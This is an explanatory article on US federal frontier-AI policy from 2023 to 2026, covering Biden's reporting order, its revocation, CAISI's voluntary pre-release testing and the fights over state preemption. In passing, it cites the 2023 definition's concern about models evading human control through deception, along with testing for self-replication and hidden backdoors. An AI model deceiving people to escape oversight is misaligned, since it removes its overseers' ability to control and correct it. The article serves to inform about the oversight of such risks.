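# US federal policy on frontier AI since 2025: voluntary release review and the Anthropic defence dispute

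## Frontier models and the federal approach before 2025

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each trained on broad data and used for tasks such as writing, programming and research. US federal policy on these models has changed a good deal since 2025. The Biden administration required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. The Trump administration dropped that requirement, and in 2026 it set up a system in which developers may let the government test a model before release. The earlier rules required less than the word "regulation" suggests, which matters in judging how much policy changed.

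The frontier moves as developers build larger systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally meant more capability, so both government rules and research use the figure.

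Governments worry about a fairly small set of abilities. A model that is good at programming may also be good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. A model with a strong grasp of biology may help an untrained person work towards a biological weapon. Developers cannot tell from a model's design whether it has these abilities, so they have to test for them. Testing should happen before release because release is hard to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model, but perhaps only after it has caused harm.

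A government may want to do some of the testing itself because developers have commercial reasons to launch on time and lack the government's classified knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons. But government testers need scarce staff and secure access to a company's most valuable property, and a slow review can delay a useful product.

### Statutes, executive orders, contracts and commitments

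A statute is a law passed by Congress. It can impose duties on private companies and set penalties for violating them, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It cannot create new law, and a later president can revoke it. When an order appears to bind a company, the president is telling an agency to use a power that Congress granted in an earlier statute. Agencies often do so by issuing regulations, which bind companies but only within the limits of that power. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), which reports on a later order, states as a general rule that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress. The Biden order shows how far a president can go by relying on an existing statute.

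A contract binds the parties who sign it, and a court will enforce it. The government can get terms by contract that it could not impose by order, as long as the company wants the sale. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that is not in itself legally enforceable, though breaking it may damage a company's reputation or its relations with the government. Both sides sign a memorandum of understanding, as they would a contract, but it usually only records what they intend to do.

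### The company commitments of 2023

The Biden administration started with voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a common set of safety practices. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. The first, which matters most here, concerns red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The companies promised to do this internally and externally for every major release within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, self-replication and social harms such as bias. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities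 with each other and with governments, guard unreleased weights against theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two pledges concern research on social risks and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The scope clause narrowed the pledges considerably. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the text illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. They therefore covered no product then on sale. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models a notable feature of the announcement. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight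 Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. The pledges therefore applied to a trailing company's next improved model, even if it was still less powerful than GPT-4.

The government had no part in the testing. Independent experts were to do some of it, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* added that nobody could enforce the commitments. It also included a comment from Paul Barrett of New York University, who welcomed the promise to test first instead of waiting for problems to appear among the public.

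The companies meant the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same ground, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argued in the commentary *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to binding rules.

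### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 affected developers by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them.

Section 4.2 drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The provision that Commerce relied on lets the president obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", where he needs it to administer the Act, and expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Because this is a power to demand information, section 4.2 required companies to share it, as the headline of Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) accurately reported.

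The companies in question were those developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". In the order's own definitions, which the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) sets out, this is a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, useful across many settings, and able (or easily modified) to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples:

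- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

Under the official text in the Federal Register (2023), developers had to report any training under way or planned and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, how the weights were secured, and the results of red-team tests, along with the measures they had taken in response. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

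The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, a developer had to report the results of any testing that it "has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Under that wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

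Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. Three days later the White House announced, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that it had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" reports. Outsiders could confirm little of this. In mid-2024 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) still rated the requirement as in progress in its tracker, partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

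In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the one-off survey a regular requirement. Under the proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), developers would notify the department each quarter of relevant activity in that quarter and plans for the next six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer met the criteria would keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. The department would keep the answers confidential. A note from the law firm Hinckley Allen, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, warned clients that failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties, though the rule would cover only a small number of well-resourced companies.

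### Where the threshold fell

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. The order therefore used compute as a proxy. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

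Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many well-known models, and a few of its figures show where the main line fell.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

GPT-4, the strongest model on the market when the companies made their promises, would have needed almost five times as much compute to reach the threshold. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which put it well above the threshold.

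These estimates vary in quality. Epoch rates its Grok 3 figure as high-precision and its GPT-4 figure, which it calculated from the hardware and the length of training, as low-precision. GPT-4 is far enough from the threshold that a moderate error would not move it to the other side. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is closer. Epoch derived that model's figure partly from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an underestimate of that size would put the model just over the threshold.

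In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch identified Grok 3 as the first model in its data to pass 10^26. xAI released it in February 2025, after President Trump revoked the order on 20 January. On Epoch's figures, then, no publicly available model crossed the main threshold while the order was in force. The reporting duty could still have applied, because it covered training and plans for training. Grok 3 must have been in preparation before the order was revoked, so xAI probably had something to report, but whether it did so is not public.

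The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, along with a condition on the speed of the network between the machines. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. Real clusters run below their maximum, so training would take longer, but the rule covered roughly the clusters on which a company could train a reportable model within weeks or months.

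A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so a rule written for a handful of companies would eventually cover many more. Training methods also become more efficient, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute and stay below the threshold. The order told Commerce to update the conditions regularly, which addresses the growing number of models better than the gains in efficiency.

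### The case for the order and the objections

Biden argued that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", that its capabilities were advancing fast and could cause a range of harms, and that the government needed ways to test systems and understand their risks before people used them. In *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House described its measures as the most sweeping ever taken to protect Americans from the risks of AI. That description overstated the order's effect on developers, whose new duty was to file reports.

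Because the Defense Production Act is about defence supply, Commerce had to make a more specific argument in 2024. It said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already used AI models, so the government needed to know who was building new models, whether they worked reliably, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It said the government also needed to know which dangerous capabilities developers had found, to judge whether the defence industry needed investment to counter them.

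Stanford's tracker recorded "pushback by companies, lobbyists, and members of Congress" against the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it as a hindrance to innovation. Concerns about cost and delay applied less to the reporting duty than to a licensing system, because the duty covered few companies and none of them had to wait for an answer. But those companies faced real penalties and had to report some of their most sensitive information, and a reporting system can lay the groundwork for stricter control.

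The choice of statute was open to a more serious objection, because a law on defence production is better suited to asking how many companies can supply the armed forces with AI than to asking whether a commercial chatbot helps amateurs with pathogens. Commerce needed the extra step about countermeasures to connect the chatbot question to defence. Critics could fairly say that if Congress wanted safety reporting from AI developers, it could pass a law requiring it. Supporters could reply that the Act's text gives broad power to collect information, and that Congress had passed no such law.

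People who wanted stronger rules criticized the order for leaving the tests to the companies and giving the government no way to act on a bad result except to ask more questions.

### The AI Safety Institute and its first agreements

Testing by the government came through a separate body. On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Its leadership was in place by February 2024, which Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) gives as the date of its launch. Its job was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. It was not a regulator and had no power to demand a model from anyone. (The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.)

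The U.S. AI Safety Institute had to ask companies for access to their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and would work with it on research into measuring capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Commerce Department and the companies later changed the terms, but the basic exchange of early access for expert feedback dates from these agreements.

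### What a developer had to do by January 2025

The table sets out the position just before the change of administration.

| Step | Basis | Status for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report training above 10^26 operations, security of weights, and red-team results | Executive Order 14110, through the Defense Production Act | Mandatory |
| Report very large computing clusters | The same | Mandatory |
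| Run safety tests before release | Company commitments of 2023 | Voluntary |
| Let the government test a model before release | Memoranda of August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic only | Voluntary |
| Get permission to train or release a model | None | Not required |

If a developer's own testers found that a new model gave real help with a biological weapon, section 4.2 required the company to tell Commerce and describe what it had done about the problem. The company could then release the model anyway, because section 4.2 did not let Commerce order a delay. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the institute under which government testers would have seen the model.

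Still, the reporting duty applied to companies whether or not they wanted to cooperate. The measures in the first two rows lost their basis on 20 January 2025, when Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The memoranda rested on the companies' consent, and ending them would have taken a separate decision.

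## The policy reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, without giving a reason related to AI. He did so through Executive Order 14148, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order revoked 78 orders and memoranda, on subjects including vaccination rules for federal workers and West Bank sanctions. Trump opened it by criticising diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. His administration gave its AI-related reasons over the following months.

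After Trump revoked Biden's order, developers no longer had to report large training runs and computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The revocation did not automatically cancel the guidance and memoranda that agencies had written in almost fifteen months of carrying out the order. Trump told two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the listed orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

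### Executive Order 14179

Three days later Trump signed an order specifically on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he set no goal for their safety.

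The order put no duty on developers. It started three pieces of work inside the government:

- Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security were to go through everything done under Biden's order and pick out whatever might conflict with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind it, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime.
- The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.
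- The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

The first task covered Commerce's proposal for quarterly reports from developers, which the department had never finalized. The second was milder than the rhetoric around it, because Trump asked for the memoranda to be revised "as necessary" and did not cancel them.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute continued after the order ended because it relied on voluntary agreements. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

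Lutnick explained the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), where he complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He added that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory. The charge against the institute was also odd because it had no power to limit anyone.

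The tasks listed in the announcement resemble the institute's earlier work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would stay within NIST, help industry write voluntary standards, and work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies on test methods. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie gave the response of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which saw the institute's "core mission" continuing under a new name.

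Some of the work did change. Lutnick asked CAISI to assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. He also wanted it to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, which is closer to trade policy than to testing. The listed risks do not include social harms such as bias, which companies had promised to test for in 2023. They also omit a model's ability to evade human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition, though the words "such as" in the list leave room for it.

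### The AI Action Plan

In July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. On its opening page, he called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan is a set of recommendations to agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the government and not to private companies.

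CAISI gained a more prominent role. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the White House wanted it to work with frontier developers to evaluate their models' national security risks, including new kinds of cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction. The White House also asked CAISI to help incorporate AI into incident response teams' standards and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" they take to affected sites. NIST and other agencies were to give priority to recruiting people who could do this work.

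The plan also addressed ordinary reliability. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* described proposals for an "evaluations ecosystem", with guidelines for agencies testing their own AI and new measurement methods from a consortium that NIST convenes. These tests would show whether a system works well enough for a regulated industry, rather than whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

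People who worried about frontier risks liked the security chapters. Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI put the federal evaluations first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. He noted the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said in the institute's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* that the administration was taking AI security and reliability seriously. Six months after revoking the main federal policy on dangerous capabilities, the White House had told its own testers to look for many of the same capabilities, but it had not restored any means of making a developer cooperate.

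### The "woke AI" order

On 23 July 2025 Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. A model should be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and should acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It should also be ideologically neutral, which under the order means partly that developers should not tilt its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

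The order binds companies only through federal contracts. Agencies were to write the two principles into new contracts after receiving guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, and a vendor that lost a contract for breaking them would pay to remove its model. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models function in the private market but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

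That distinction is reasonable, because any buyer may specify what it wants, but it is harder to apply than it looks. A developer usually sells agencies a version of its commercial model, so a condition on federal purchases can also affect what other customers get. People also disagree about which answers are neutral, and the contracting agency makes the first judgement.

### What ended and what continued

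The only federal duty aimed directly at frontier developers ended in January 2025. It was based on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had not repealed, so a president could still try to use the Act again.

Some of Biden's AI policies outlasted Trump's first day in office. Six days before leaving office, Biden had signed an order on building data centres and power supply for AI. Trump left it in force until 23 July, when he revoked it with his own order, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

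The same agency continued to test models on the same voluntary terms, but the word "safety" was removed from its name. The reversal therefore changed less for developers than the language on either side implied. It mattered most for a company that wanted no contact with the government, because federal officials would now learn of a dangerous capability only if the developer told them or if they found it in a model they had been allowed to test or could buy.

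### The case for the reversal and the replies

Officials in the administration made three main arguments. First, they presented AI as a race, above all with China, in which anything that slowed American companies helped an adversary. Second, they said regulation was harmful in itself. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive restriction would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Third, they suspected that rules presented as safety measures served political ends, as Lutnick's remark about censorship shows. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, later voiced the same suspicion about a state law on discrimination. In a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), he wrote, "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI."

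Critics replied that speed and protection were separate goals and that the administration was pursuing only speed. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has repeatedly made this argument. When the White House published its legislative proposals in March 2026, EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

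The argument about cost is weak against Biden's reporting duty, which covered only a few large firms, though it would have become stronger as more models passed the compute threshold. The argument about the race depends on how much a filing requirement slows a company down, which the administration did not estimate. That argument is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which said the government needed to know what frontier models could do.

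Rules on bias gave more grounds for suspecting political motives than tests for cyberattacks or pathogens did. In practice the administration made roughly the same distinction. It kept the security tests and targeted the rules on discrimination, the most important of which were by then in state law.

### The moratorium in Congress

With no federal statute on AI, state legislatures wrote their own. They introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies complained that they would have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. CCIA estimated that overriding the state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue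 from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends largely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Preemption therefore requires a federal law, and Republicans in Congress tried to pass one in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that summer's budget bill.

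The Senate version relied on money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that helps states extend high-speed internet. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the bill added $500 million to the fund, 1.2% of its size, and used that sum to put conditions on all of it. She said the federal agency in charge could take back money already promised to a state, and the moratorium would apply when the state received it again. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, read the conditions more narrowly.

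On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not enact that either.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states require companies to build ideological bias into models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders. His only example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force a model to give false answers.

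An executive order cannot preempt a state law, so Trump looked for other ways to put pressure on states. His order directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. In a commentary on the order, LawAI expected the task force to rely on two arguments, that a state law burdens interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. LawAI noted that the task force could also use any other legal theory.

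The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including at least those that make models alter truthful outputs and those that compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. States with listed laws would lose access, as far as federal law allowed, to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over for purposes other than building networks. Agencies were also to consider attaching conditions to other grants, such as a promise by the state not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

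The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when a state law that alters a model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Trump also asked his advisers for a proposal to Congress. The proposal could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing over laws on those subjects.

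Butler responded that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". This is hard to dispute legally, and the order did not eliminate any. It was less clear whether lawsuits and the threat of losing money would persuade states to back down anyway.

### What the campaign had achieved by late 2026

| Step in the December order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Announced on 9 January; merged into a broader task force in the autumn |
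| Commerce list of "onerous" laws | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; still unpublished after the Justice Department joined the Colorado suit in April |
| Conditions on broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | Still not issued on 30 September |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; not final in late November |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline runs only from publication of the list |
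| Proposal to Congress | None | Published on 20 March; no statute followed |

The administration came closest to a victory in Colorado. The state's law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, required both developers and users of AI systems to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and the federal government joined the case on 24 April. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, told Fox News that this was its first constitutional challenge in an AI case.

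On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests that the lawsuits helped bring about the change, though it does not show how much. The case also did not test the theories in Trump's order. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department's press statement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not mention effects on other states. An equal protection argument also has little bearing on state laws calling for frontier developers to publish safety plans, so even a win in court would have left those laws in place.

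In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view of a case.

The task force had been created solely to challenge state laws. By the autumn the Justice Department had folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported. The new body focuses mainly on crime and foreign misuse of AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the old group's work, together with the department's civil lawsuits on AI, as one of six functions.

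The FTC acted late. In a proposed policy statement, its two voting commissioners said that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads its statute, and a court would still have to decide whether that reading was right.

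Even without being carried out, the funding threat held up money for every state, whatever its AI laws. About $21 billion of BEAD money remained after states had planned their networks. In March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, postponed its guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Lutnick promised the guidance within a couple of months, and NTIA's head promised it for the summer. In September, senators from both parties wrote to ask where it was. New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million waiting, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

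Lawmakers in Virginia held back on AI bills partly because of the federal threat, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The threat had less effect in other states. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over CCIA's objections, and 29 states had enacted AI legislation by the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Its analysts thought federal pressure might have reduced the number of states passing laws but had not dramatically reduced the number of laws passed.

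### Preemption returns to Congress

A lasting override of state laws still required a statute. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used, and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and protections for children.

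This was much narrower than the moratorium, but it still drew objections from both parties. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, at a debate covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and leave matters such as fraud and deepfakes to the states. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued at the same debate that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses. He said companies wanted one harmonised approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

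The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the bargaining by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Trahan began to rewrite the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Butler had been asking for something similar, a national law that matched the strongest state protections. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Such a federal minimum would let states keep adding stricter rules, which the industry had wanted Congress to prevent. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

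## The testing agreements with the Commerce Department

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, to bring them into line with Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. CAISI did not name Meta or Amazon, which had both joined the White House commitments of 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but that depends on whether Meta and Amazon count as major.

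### What the companies agreed to

NIST summarised the terms in a short press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate a company's models before and after their public release, and do research with the company. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists convened by CAISI, regularly gives feedback. Testing can also take place in classified environments, where officials can use knowledge of weapons that they could not share with a company's own testers.

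NIST mentioned no minimum test period and no power to delay a release, and it did not promise to publish the findings. It expected the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the company to decide what to fix. It also expected the government to understand AI capabilities and international competition better.

The legal form of the new agreements is less clear. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST called the three new documents "agreements". It also lists a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, so CAISI does use instruments other than MOUs. CAISI describes its agreements with developers as voluntary.

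CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the same "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick named in 2025. A company can also agree to broader work. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that the joint work would also assess safeguards and help reduce "large-scale public safety risks". Microsoft signed a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, so both governments may test the same model.

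The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order requiring clearance before new models were released. The companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, so the reports probably do not explain why they signed. But a company has good reason to help shape voluntary testing if it expects testing to become compulsory.

### From access to report

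A test starts when a company gives CAISI access to a model, often one that will still answer dangerous requests. Developers normally train their models to refuse such requests. Testers who see only refusals learn how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Removing the safeguards lets CAISI measure that ability. The safeguards need a separate test, because a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none.

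The testers also have to set the model up so that the test reflects what it can do. For a cyber test, they connect it to software that lets it run commands, look at the results and try again. A model used this way is called an agent. An agent usually solves more tasks when it has more time and computing power, so the testers fix the amount of each. They then give it tasks with answers they can check, and compare its success rate with those of other models. The findings go to the developer, which can change the model or strengthen its safeguards, and to officials elsewhere in the government.

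CAISI has published little about how it tests particular unreleased American models. Its reports on Chinese models describe its methods in much more detail. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can run those models on computers it controls without asking permission.

### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the results on 1 May as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

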